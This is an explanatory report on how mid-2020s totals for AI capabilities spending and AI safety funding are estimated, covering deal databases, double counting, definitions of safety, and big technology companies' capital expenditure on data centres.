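# Spending on AI capabilities and on AI safety in the mid-2020s, and how the totals are estimated

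## What the two totals are meant to measure

Capabilities spending is money spent on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems more powerful, or on the computing capacity to build and run them. AI safety funding is money for work meant to prevent harm from those systems. Most estimates for the mid-2020s put capabilities spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Estimates of safety funding range from about $100 million to nearly $2 billion, depending on the year and on what the estimator counts. People who argue about AI policy or philanthropy often compare the two as a ratio, which others then repeat without the definitions behind it.

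No single source gives either total, so estimators combine company accounts, databases of investment deals, government budgets, lists of grants and counts of staff. Two careful estimators can reach very different totals just because they count different things.

### Who pays

Investors pay for a large part of AI development by buying shares in AI companies. Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta pay for another part by building data centres and filling them with chips, partly for their own models and partly to rent out. Governments also contribute public money. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, reports that Chinese state-backed investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Customers contribute too, since AI companies spend their subscription income on more computing.

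Safety work has fewer backers, and one, Coefficient Giving, is much larger than the rest. Known until recently as Open Philanthropy, it mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has asked other donors to enter the field, partly because its main funding partner is not well placed to support every organisation that needs money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another long-standing funder, has for most of its existence distributed the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

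AI companies employ safety teams, and some also give money to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the *AI Safety Fund* in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn support the fund, which totals just over $10 million. Governments pay for public bodies that test or regulate advanced models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, cites the EU AI Office, the American CAISI and the British AISI as examples. Universities pay professors and doctoral students who work on safety, often with grants from a government or a foundation.

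This mix of funders is mostly Western. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety organisations in China have almost no money because the country's charity rules make them hard to fund, even where rich donors exist. That leaves the Chinese state to lead, and an estimate that counts only foundation grants will miss the state's contribution.

The two groups of payers overlap. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) profiles founders and investors who made or multiplied their fortunes in technology, invested in AI, and now donate to work on its consequences.

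### Different kinds of money

Many misleading comparisons start with two amounts that are both in dollars but describe different things.

A foundation that gives $10 million a year for six years has a yearly flow of $10 million and an accumulated stock of $60 million. The Chinese figure of $184 billion is a stock built up over 24 years. It averages under $8 billion a year, though it was surely not spread evenly. The safety figure of $3.5 billion in grants, from the charitable funding platform Manifund's public database Trace, is also a stock, with dated grants going back to 2007. Because both totals cover many years, neither should be compared directly with a one-year figure.

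A commitment is money that a donor has promised or approved, and a disbursement is money that the donor has paid out. If a donor signs a three-year grant of $9 million in December 2025 and pays $3 million each January from 2026, its commitments for 2025 are $9 million and its disbursements are zero. The gap can be large. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives to the field, relays a September 2026 press report that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

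Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on things that last, such as buildings and chips. Running costs are what it spends on day-to-day operation. If a company buys $50 million of chips and pays $20 million for electricity and engineers in the same year, its capex is $50 million and its running costs are $20 million. Accountants then spread the price of the chips over their useful life as depreciation, say $10 million a year for five years. An estimator who adds the purchase price to those yearly charges counts the chips twice. Rented machines can also be counted twice, because the developer records the rent as a running cost and the cloud company that owns the machines has already recorded them as capex.

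The rented machines are one case of double counting, which means adding the same dollar twice because it passes through two parties that are both included in the total. In a simpler case, a donor gives $1 million to a fund, which passes all of it to a laboratory. The laboratory has $1 million to spend, but adding the donor's gift to the fund's grant gives $2 million.

Real chains are longer, as LiveMint's *Who's really making money from the AI boom?* shows. It traces payments from start-ups that buy AI services from OpenAI or Anthropic, to the cloud companies that rent computing to those developers, to the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and then to the manufacturers behind them. Adding up every company's outlays along that chain would count the original dollar several times. Estimates of safety spending have the same problem on a smaller scale. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation,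 announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, among others. All three already appear in lists of funders, so an estimator can add up what the funders give or what organisations like FAR.AI receive, but not both.

### What an estimator decides before counting

The biggest decision in measuring capabilities spending is whether to count the whole AI industry or only the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Stanford HAI's investment data cover AI companies of every sort, including makers of drones, legal software and medical tools. Someone worried about highly capable general-purpose systems may see little reason to compare spending on safety research with investment in accounting software. But much of the wider industry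 buys from the frontier developers and so helps pay for their next models, which is an argument for counting more than the frontier developers.

Capabilities spending can be defined to include only research or also the computing that serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a theoretical economics paper, divides a developer's computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Only capability research directly makes the next model stronger. This report also counts the capacity to run models as capabilities spending, because the same chips can be used for research or for running models, and company accounts rarely separate the two.

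Estimates of AI spending in 2025 vary widely depending on these choices. The research firm Gartner, as LiveMint reports, projects worldwide spending on AI at $2.52 trillion in 2026, up 44 per cent, which implies about $1.75 trillion in 2025. Stanford HAI puts corporate investment in AI companies in 2025 at $581.7 billion. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing that year, roughly half of it on research and development and the rest on serving users. An estimate of "AI spending" in 2025 could therefore be $1.75 trillion or, if it counted only research computing at one leading developer, about $8 billion. Both would be arithmetically correct, though the first is more than 200 times the second.

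The term "safety" also varies in scope, though less widely. In the narrow sense, it covers work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of highly capable systems or someone using them to build a biological weapon. Estimators who use this sense leave out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs. They usually argue that those problems are more visible and attract money from elsewhere, whereas severe risks are neglected. The broad sense also includes work on computer security, misuse, society's resilience to AI and the harms AI causes today.

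The two senses of AI safety overlap. Research on political deepfakes deals with a present-day harm, but some of it would also bear on severe risks if manipulated elections made states less stable, and so worse at handling dangerous technology. It is hard to say what fraction of such research a narrow count should include, and most narrow counts include none.

Funding from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, is a clear example of spending that fits the broad sense of safety. The coalition promised $500 million over five years to put human interests at the forefront of AI's spread into daily life, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). An estimator using the broad sense might enter $100 million a year for it, while one using the narrow sense would have to check the individual grants and might count very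 little. Observer uses a still wider scope, which includes AI-assisted disease research and an experiment with unconditional cash payments. Most broad definitions of safety would exclude both.

The same decision affects a single funder's total. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of 89 recommended organisations to one or two causes, based on their websites, and puts about 86 per cent of the money, a little over $29 million, under AI. Manifund's table of AI safety funders lists $35 million for SFF that year, in effect the fund's whole giving. The difference is tolerable for SFF, but if a funder gave mostly to health or the natural sciences, most of a total counted this way would be unrelated to AI. Classifying thousands of grants by hand is slow, and Manifund warns that AI did most of the cause labelling in its Trace database and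 may have made errors.

Each total needs rules for assigning money to years and converting currencies. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 accounts include the second half of 2024. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, which Manifund converts to between €7 million and €17 million a year. To include this in a dollar total, an estimator must choose a figure in that range and an exchange rate, either the rate on the day of the commitment or an average for each year of payment.

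### Work that fits neither column

Some work makes AI systems both safer and more useful. The standard example is training on human feedback. People read pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. Engineers use these judgements to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The markers can favour honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests, which gives developers some control over how a model behaves. Safety researchers helped to develop the method for that reason. But the markers also favour clear answers that do what the user asked, and customers pay for a model that gives them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way before releasing it in November 2022, and LiveMint traces the present wave of spending to that launch.

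The cost of feedback training is hard to assign to either total. Counting all of it as safety would credit companies with a sacrifice when they had good commercial reasons to spend the money, while counting all of it as capabilities would ignore a real reduction in harm. Splitting it requires a percentage that outsiders cannot observe and that the companies themselves may not be able to give. A more principled rule is to count as safety only what a company would not have spent for commercial reasons alone. If it spends $10 million on feedback training and would have spent $9 million anyway to make a saleable product, the safety share is $1 million. The weakness of this rule is that the $9 million is a guess about what the company would have spent if it had considered only sales.

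Other work also serves two purposes. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from criminals and guards the developer's most valuable asset. Research into how a model reaches its answers can reveal deception or help engineers fix ordinary faults. The overlap also matters in theory. Within the simple rules that Gan tests, a developer loses little by fixing the share of computing for safety research before anyone knows how well that research will work, unless the research also advances capabilities.

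Data providers rarely separate safety spending from capabilities spending. Stanford HAI's largest category of private investment, at $143.2 billion in 2025, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so a company that sells safety testing could be counted in the same category as one that trains frontier models. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that appears in lists of safety funders, also pays for work that speeds up AI capabilities.

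The dispute over mixed work is mostly about the size of safety funding, because misclassifying such work affects the safety total far more than the capabilities total. The 2025 column of Manifund's table adds up to about $566 million. Moving $100 million of mixed work from one side to the other would change that sum by almost 18 per cent, but Stanford HAI's figure for corporate investment by less than 0.02 per cent.

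### Headline figures

The amounts below use different definitions, and several overlap, so they cannot be added together. The two Manifund sums leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

| Side | Year | Amount | What is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 2024 | $253.0 billion | Corporate investment in AI companies worldwide: private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings | Stanford HAI |
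| Capabilities | 2025 | $581.7 billion | The same | Stanford HAI |
| Capabilities | 2025 | $344.7 billion | Private investment alone | Stanford HAI |
| Capabilities | 2025 | $16.3 billion | OpenAI's spending on computing, for research and for customers | Stanford HAI |
| Capabilities | 2026, projected | $2.52 trillion | Worldwide spending on AI, by Gartner's wide definition | LiveMint |
| Safety | 2024 | $41 million | All giving through SFF, most of it for AI | Manifund |
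| Safety | 2025 | $409 million | Published grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, for AI and other catastrophic risks | Manifund |
| Safety | 2025 | about $566 million | Sum of giving by eight funders, including the $409 million above; some money may appear twice | Manifund |
| Safety | 2026, expected | about $1.85 billion | Sum for 13 funders, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for catastrophic risks of all kinds | Manifund |
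| Safety | Five years from October 2025 | $500 million | Humanity AI's commitment, for broad aims | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |

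## Investment in AI companies and the figure of over $250 billion

People who compare AI investment with safety funding often give the 2024 investment figure as "over $250 billion". The figure comes from Kariuki (2025), who wrote the economy chapter of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and put global corporate investment in AI that year at $252.3 billion, up 25.5 per cent from 2023. It is a total of deals, including what investors paid for shares in AI companies and what companies paid to take over other companies. It doesn't measure spending on building AI systems, though many writers use it that way.

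Many of them also wrongly call it "private investment", which is only one of the four components and came to $150.8 billion in 2024. Stanford's wording probably caused the error. The first highlight in Kariuki's chapter is headed "Global private AI investment hits record high with 26% growth", but the next sentence gives the corporate total of $252.3 billion. The web version, Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), repeats it. The heading seems to mix two series. Corporate investment grew by about 26 per cent but was well below its 2021 peak of $360.7 billion. Private investment reached a record high but grew by 44.5 per cent.

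### How Quid finds and counts the deals

Stanford HAI gets its deal data from Quid, a data analysis company that holds profiles of more than 8 million listed and unlisted companies. Quid takes most of its information on companies and deals from the financial database Capital IQ and fills gaps with data from Crunchbase, which helps it cover young start-ups.

Quid identifies AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The published method sets no minimum for how much of a company's business must depend on AI. A payroll software company that advertises an AI assistant could therefore qualify, and everything it raised would count. A company that makes cooling equipment for data centres might not qualify, even if AI developers were its main customers. Companies also have good reason to put "AI" on their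 websites when investors are looking for it, so some of the growth in the total may come from relabelling.

Quid then applies a size threshold of $1.5 million, which, according to Kariuki's notes, applies to the total a company has received since 2013 or 2014 (the chapter gives both starting dates). A deal of $300,000 can therefore count if the company has raised enough altogether. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the series, defines private investment as investment in AI companies of more than $1.5 million, wording that is easy to misread as a minimum deal size. The threshold hardly affects the total. If it excluded a thousand companies that had each raised almost $1.5 million over ten years, the loss would average about $150 million a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of the total for 2024.

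Finally, Quid sorts the deals into types and adds up the disclosed amounts. For 2024 it found 3,526 private investment deals, 207 of them without a published amount. For 2023 it found 3,977, of which 680 had no published amount. The totals for both years are therefore too low, probably by more for 2023, and some of the reported growth between them may reflect better disclosure. Dividing the 2024 total of $150.79 billion by the 3,319 deals with known amounts gives $45.4 million, the average deal size that Kariuki reports.

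Quid's notes also mention a limit of 7,000 companies. The limit seems to apply only to Quid's maps of related companies, since Kariuki counts 6,956 newly funded AI companies in the United States since 2013 and another 1,605 in China. Other parts of the method are harder to check. Our World in Data (2025), writing about Quid's figures for generative AI, warned that the source does not fully disclose its methodology or what it includes.

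### The four kinds of deal

The deals differ in who receives the money, which depends on whether the buyer gets newly issued shares or shares that somebody already owns.

In a private investment, a company raises money by selling new shares or debt to one or more investors it has chosen. For example, OpenAI sold $6.6 billion of new shares in October 2024. "Private" refers to how the company sells, so the buyer can be a listed company or a government. Because Quid includes debt, part of this category is lending that the company will have to repay.

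In a public offering, a company sells shares or other securities to the general public. Tempus AI, which uses AI to analyse medical data, raised $410.7 million this way in June 2024. The offering valued the whole company at over $6 billion, but only the amount raised is investment. News reports often put the valuation in the headline, so estimators who build their own list of deals need to be careful not to count it as investment.

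The other two categories cover purchases of existing ownership stakes. Quid classifies the purchase of less than half of a company as a minority stake, and the purchase of more than half as a merger or acquisition. When the chipmaker AMD bought the Finnish AI laboratory Silo AI for about $665 million in August 2024, the money went to Silo AI's owners.

| Component, in billions of dollars | 2024, as first published | 2024, as restated | 2025 |
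|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 150.79 | 151.48 | 344.66 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 92.19 | 92.19 | 214.44 |
| Minority stakes and public offerings together | 9.35 | 9.35 | 22.59 |
| Total | 252.33 | 253.02 | 581.69 |

The first column comes from Kariuki and the other two from Stanford HAI's 2026 edition. Neither edition labels the amounts for minority stakes and public offerings in these years, so the third row is the total minus the first two rows.

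### Why other figures for the same year differ

The 2026 edition raised the total for 2024 by $0.69 billion, all of it in private investment. Quid keeps adding companies to its database, so later editions can revise the totals for earlier years. This revision explains why some writers give $252 billion for 2024 and others give $253 billion. The total for 2022 was also about $253 billion, so that figure could refer to 2022 or 2024 if no year is given.

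Stanford HAI's total of $581.7 billion for 2025 is 2.3 times the restated total for 2024. It includes $344.7 billion of private investment, of which $285.9 billion went to companies in the United States. The method notes in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) list the same search terms, threshold and deal definitions as the year before, with the dates moved forward one year, so the increase doesn't come from a change in the written rules. Much of it comes from very large deals. Quid counted 28 private investments of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15, and OpenAI's $40 billion round in March was almost 12 per cent of the year's private investment worldwide. Because a few such deals can move the whole series, one year's growth doesn't reliably predict the next year's.

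Our World in Data also shows different values because it converts the series into constant 2021 dollars, using the American consumer price index. Consumer prices in the United States averaged about 15.8 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2021, so the original total for 2024 becomes 252.3 ÷ 1.158, or about $218 billion. *The AI Investment Gold Rush* (2026), a blog post by the market research company BCC Research, gives global corporate investment in 2024 as $218 billion, up 22 per cent, without explaining the adjustment. Both numbers match the Stanford series after adjustment for inflation, so this is almost certainly the same estimate and not a second, lower one.

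Private investment reached $150.8 billion in 2024, above the previous record of $145.4 billion set in 2021. Adjusted for inflation, however, the 2024 figure is only about $130 billion in 2021 dollars, so the claim of a record in Stanford's heading no longer holds.

Our World in Data chose consumer prices because nobody publishes a price index for the things that AI companies buy. The adjusted series therefore measures what the money could have bought in the wider economy rather than how much computing it bought, and the price of some important AI technology has fallen quickly. The unadjusted figure is simpler to compare with safety funding in the same year. A comparison in constant dollars requires converting both figures, because comparing $218 billion with safety grants in 2024 dollars would make the capabilities figure about 14 per cent too small.

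Other organisations make their own counts of deals, and most include fewer kinds. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) presents a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The series covers private-market investment, such as venture capital, from 2015 to 2024 and excludes investment in listed companies. The comparable Stanford figure is the $150.8 billion of private investment, also converted into 2021 dollars. Comparing the series with the $252.3 billion would make the two sources appear to disagree when they mostly measure different things.

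The AI funding totals quoted from Crunchbase, PitchBook and the OECD also usually refer to venture capital. The closest Stanford figure for 2025 is therefore $344.7 billion, though a count of venture capital alone should be lower, because Quid's private investment figure also includes private equity and debt. Each tracker also decides for itself which companies count as AI companies and when to record a deal. If one tracker recorded all of a round as large as OpenAI's $40 billion when it was announced and another waited for the money to arrive, their yearly totals could differ by tens of billions of dollars. Agreement between Crunchbase and Quid is only weak confirmation, because Quid takes some of its data from Crunchbase.

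### Spending that the total leaves out

The $252.3 billion figure underestimates total spending on AI capabilities. Our World in Data notes that it excludes companies' internal research and development, their capital expenditure and public funding. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) lists the same exclusions for the generative AI series, along with wages. For example, when Google pays its own researchers out of its advertising income, there is no deal for Quid to record.

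The figure includes some public money, because Quid's notes list governments among the investors whose stakes it records. It largely leaves out state support that reaches AI companies in other ways, such as research grants and China's government-backed funds.

The sources disagree about whether the series includes listed companies. Our World in Data says it excludes them. Kariuki describes a search that covers both listed and unlisted companies, and the notes don't say that Quid drops the listed ones afterwards. Neither description would count what Microsoft or Google spends on its own AI work, which is the most important case. But they differ on purchases of listed companies, such as the chip-design company Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, which makes engineering software. Synopsys announced the deal in January 2024, and Kariuki includes it in a timeline of the year's main AI events.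 The published totals don't show whether Quid counted the deal for 2024, but if it did, the deal made up 38 per cent of that year's total for mergers and acquisitions.

Some payments resemble acquisitions but don't fit Quid's definition well. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid $650 million to license its models. Kariuki's timeline labels this an acquisition, but Microsoft did not buy a majority of Inflection's shares, so it should not count as one by Quid's definition. Google's deal with Character.AI that August is less clear, because Google hired the founders and licensed the technology, but about $2.5 billion went to buying out the shareholders.

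### Money that builds nothing new

The total of over $250 billion is too high as an estimate of new money for AI development. Mergers and acquisitions made up over a third of it in 2024, and the money in an acquisition goes to the company's existing owners. AMD's purchase of Silo AI, for example, did not itself add any researchers or computers.

I think some acquisitions help AI development indirectly. Founders sometimes put the proceeds into new start-ups, and investors fund start-ups partly because they hope for a profitable sale. AMD may also have given Silo AI a bigger research budget than its previous owners could afford. But these benefits don't justify counting the purchase price.

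Including the price AMD paid for an acquisition overstates the total, because any money the founders reinvest is counted again as private investment, and any increase in the research budget belongs under AMD's own spending.

The total can count the same money twice. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion and also bought IO, an AI hardware start-up, for $6.5 billion. Suppose Quid counted both deals. If OpenAI paid for IO in cash from its fundraising, the $6.5 billion appears first as private investment and again as an acquisition. If OpenAI paid in its own shares, the total rises by $6.5 billion even though no cash changed hands.

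Much of the money that reaches companies goes to businesses that do not develop frontier AI. In 2024, medical and healthcare companies received $11 billion of private investment, and companies that manage and process data received $16.6 billion. These companies may use AI heavily, but few are frontier developers.

### Narrower cuts

A common way to get a closer estimate of investment in frontier AI is to count only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and similar material. Kariuki puts private investment in generative AI companies at $33.9 billion in 2024, up 18.7 per cent from 2023. That is 22.5 per cent of all private investment in AI and about 13 per cent of the $252.3 billion. American companies received $29.0 billion of the $33.9 billion.

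Quid finds these companies with a second keyword search, for "generative AI", "gen AI" or "generative artificial intelligence". The search would include a small company that sells marketing copy written by someone else's model if the company used one of these phrases, but it might miss a laboratory that described itself only as an AI research company. Our World in Data also warns that some misclassification is possible.

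The 2026 edition gives another reason for caution about the $33.9 billion figure for 2024. Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2025, which it describes as an increase of over 200 per cent. The increase from $33.9 billion would be about 400 per cent, and "over 200 per cent" would be an odd, though not false, way to describe that. If the increase was only a little above 200 per cent, the revised figure for 2024 would be close to $57 billion. Quid may have reclassified many companies since the first estimate, in which case $33.9 billion is much too low by the newer standard. The 2026 edition doesn't label the 2024 amount, so for now $33.9 billion is best quoted as the 2025 edition's figure.

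Another option is to use Quid's breakdown by focus area. Its largest category in 2024, AI infrastructure, research and governance, received $37.3 billion. Kariuki attributes its size to large investments in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. This category and the generative AI figure come from the same pool of private investment and probably share many of the same companies, so adding them together would probably count some investments twice.

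### From $252.3 billion to new money for developers

Suppose an estimator wants to know how much new money investors gave AI developers in 2024 and starts from the original total of $252.3 billion.

The estimator first subtracts the $92.2 billion of mergers and acquisitions, assuming that all of it went to previous owners, which leaves $160.1 billion. Subtracting the $9.35 billion of minority stakes and public offerings then leaves the $150.8 billion of private investment. Minority stakes also pay existing owners, but a public offering can bring a company new money. Since the published figures don't separate the two, the estimator assumes that none of this money was new, which makes the result too low by at most $9.35 billion.

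Treating all of that as new money also assumes that companies received the full amount in 2024, that none of the lending replaced older loans, and that deals without a published amount were too small to change the total much. The first assumption is doubtful for very large rounds, which investors sometimes pay in instalments.

The estimator then keeps only the $37.3 billion that went to AI infrastructure, research and governance, and assumes that this category contains all the developers and nothing else. That assumption is not quite right, because the category's name suggests it also covers companies that supply computing or help others govern their AI systems, and Quid may have put some developers elsewhere. Using the generative AI figure instead would give $33.9 billion.

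Adding up individual deals gives a rough lower bound. Kariuki's timeline for 2024 includes $6.6 billion for OpenAI, $6 billion for xAI, $4 billion from Amazon for Anthropic, $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence, $640 million for Mistral AI and $500 million for Cohere. These deals, all for companies that develop their own models, total about $18.7 billion. The timeline covers only some of the year's events, so the real amount was almost certainly higher.

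On these assumptions, developers received between $19 billion and $37 billion of new money from investors in 2024, or 7 to 15 per cent of the headline total. This range may overstate what they could spend freely, since some investors also sell computing to the developers they fund and get part of the money back.

For 2025, the same steps reduce the total of $581.7 billion to $344.7 billion of private investment, and then to $143.2 billion for the infrastructure and research category. That category's share of the total rose from 15 per cent to about 25 per cent. Some of the rise may come from relabelling, because the 2026 edition added "models" to the category's name and changed several other category names. But the amount in the category nearly quadrupled, and relabelling is unlikely to explain most of that increase in a year when OpenAI alone raised $40 billion and Anthropic raised $13 billion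 in a single round.

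## What companies spend on data centres, research and computing

Much of the money spent on AI is not part of any deal, so an estimator who wants to include it has to count spending directly, starting from company accounts. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta took in $498 billion from their ordinary business and spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment, according to the Turkish financial site Hisse.net in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

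Company accounts give precise figures for capital spending but little detail about what the equipment is for. Estimates therefore become less reliable as they narrow from total capital spending to frontier research.

### From a cash-flow statement to a four-company total

Listed American companies publish a cash-flow statement every quarter in their filings with the stock market regulator (Form 10-Q for a quarter, Form 10-K for a full year). The statement separates cash from running the business, cash the company invests, and cash it raises from or returns to lenders and shareholders. Capex is in the investing part, usually as "purchases of property and equipment". To get a yearly total for the four companies, an estimator adds up that line for each of them over four calendar quarters. For Microsoft, this means taking two quarters from each of two financial years.

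A company can also obtain a data centre through a finance lease, a lease so long that the company has practically bought the building. The purchases line omits the building because the company pays little cash on the first day, but some companies and analysts include its value in capex anyway.

Two counts of the third quarter of 2026 show the effect. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of the four companies' spending, gives over $210 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $207 billion. Nearly all of the difference is in Amazon's spending, which is $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's count and $75.8 billion in Finance.ua's, probably because Fitzgerald adds finance leases. The gap is wider over nine months, at more than $515 billion in Fitzgerald's count and $496.7 billion in the Turkish count.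 Both have about $132 billion for Alphabet, and Meta accounts for less than $3 billion of the gap, so at least $15 billion comes from Amazon and Microsoft.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a Financial Times count of $410 billion for the four companies' capex in 2025. That figure probably includes finance leases, because cash purchases in the first nine months came to $257.4 billion. Without leases, spending would have had to rise from $113 billion in the third quarter to $153 billion in the fourth to reach the total.

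Fitzgerald's comparisons imply a total of about $250 billion for 2024. This is almost the same as the AI Index figure for corporate investment that year, but the two measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

The $725 billion for 2026 is a plan, which the companies announced with their first-quarter results and have since changed. Fitzgerald tracks their guidance through the year, in billions of dollars:

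| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Sum of the rows | 630–660 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

A 2026 figure should be quoted with the month of the guidance, because the total rose by roughly $85 billion between January and October. The October figures still depend heavily on fourth-quarter spending. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September. To reach even the bottom of its range, it must spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41 per cent more than in its record third quarter.

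### What the capex total misses

An accounting decision can change a company's reported capex without changing what it builds. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated useful life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. One test in American accounting rules classes a lease as a finance lease if it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies often take to mean 75 per cent or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if the building is expected to last 15 years, but only 60 per cent if it is expected to last 25. In the latter case the lease can count as an operating lease, which is treated as ordinary rent and left out of capex.

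If Microsoft leases a new data centre worth $3 billion, its reported capex could rise by $3 billion at the start of the lease under the old estimate, but not at all under the new one. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reports that the company's capex forecast came in below Wall Street's estimates after the change, though Microsoft said its spending plans were the same. Its capex figures from before and after July 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable. The later cut from $175 billion to $170 billion happened instead because other companies delivered capacity late. Microsoft (2026) publishes outlook slides with its earnings calls that show such changes, and estimators should read them alongside the cash-flow statement.

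Joint projects can also keep a data centre out of the total. Meta owns 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners' share, about $33 billion, won't appear in Meta's capex during construction, and Fitzgerald isn't sure whether Meta's own $8 billion will appear either.

Totals based on the four American companies leave out other companies' spending. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Some of that presumably pays for rockets and satellites, but a total without SpaceX is now noticeably incomplete. The totals also omit specialised cloud companies, Oracle and the Chinese technology groups. Estimators use the four mainly because their accounts are public, detailed and easy to compare.

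Even good secondary sources can conflict with the companies' own statements, so they are worth checking. Stanford HAI writes that Google reported more than $150 billion of capex in 2025. Quartz reports that Alphabet's guidance that autumn was $91 billion to $93 billion for the full year. Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that Alphabet spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which fits its guidance and makes $150 billion very unlikely.

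### How much of the capex is for AI

None of the four companies publishes a dollar figure for its AI capex. Each gives a few clues.

Amazon's accounts separate spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, from its other spending. Fitzgerald reports that AWS received $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. Those amounts give a share of 65 per cent, though he puts it at over 73 per cent. Most of the rest presumably pays for warehouses, vehicles and other parts of the retail business. Excluding all non-AWS spending reduces the four-company total for the quarter from about $210 billion to $183 billion, 87 per cent of the original figure.

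After that, the companies offer only descriptions. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments, but the same infrastructure serves search, YouTube and cloud customers. Directions on Microsoft (2025), which follows the company for business customers, reports that roughly half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion capex in the third quarter of 2025 went on processors. These included the graphics chips that run AI models and ordinary processors, some for product research and some to replace old equipment. The other half went on long-lived assets such as buildings. A data centre full of AI chips clearly belongs in an AI total, but many data centres hold both AI chips and ordinary processors.

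Hardware sales provide a rough check. The market research company IDC tracks servers and storage for AI work, and Fernandez (2026) reports its figures for the third quarter of 2025. Buyers worldwide spent $84 billion on AI servers, nearly 98 per cent of the market, and more than 86 per cent of the market was for cloud and shared use. This implies around $74 billion of AI hardware for cloud operators of all kinds. The four companies' capex that quarter was $113 billion, so AI servers and storage would have made up about 65 per cent of it if the four had bought all the hardware in the cloud category. They certainly bought less, so the actual share was lower. But their AI total should also include buildings, power equipment and networks, which IDC's figures leave out, so the total AI share could be higher than 65 per cent.

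Another method uses spending in a year before the AI boom as a baseline and attributes all later growth to AI. If a company spent $30 billion annually before ChatGPT and spends $100 billion now, the method counts $70 billion as AI spending. This is easy to apply, but it can overestimate AI spending because the ordinary cloud business would have grown anyway. It can also underestimate it because Google and Meta were already buying AI hardware for search and recommendations before the boom.

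A range of 60 to 85 per cent seems reasonable for 2025. Amazon's accounts partly support the upper end, if the split in 2025 resembled the one in 2026. The lower end is a judgement about mixed-use buildings and ordinary servers, and another estimator could reasonably choose 50 per cent.

### Who uses the computing

Cloud companies build capacity for many kinds of customers, so AI capex still covers much more than frontier development. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI computing. Their frontier laboratories use much less than that, because Google rents chips to outside customers and both companies run large recommendation systems. Epoch AI assigns each laboratory about half of its parent's computing, which it calls a "first-pass guess". This gives the two laboratories together roughly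 15 per cent of the world total. On that basis, the five developers with the most computing probably had access to less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

The estimate depends heavily on this guess. If the two laboratories used three quarters of their parents' computing, their share of the world total would rise to about 25 per cent. Alphabet and Meta know the true fraction, but outsiders have no accounts from which to calculate it.

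Companies divide their computing spending between research and serving users. The best evidence of this split comes from OpenAI, which rented practically all its computing in 2024, so its cloud bill covered nearly everything it used. Epoch AI started from press reports that broke down these costs, which gave about $5 billion for research and development and about $2 billion for inference (running finished models for users).

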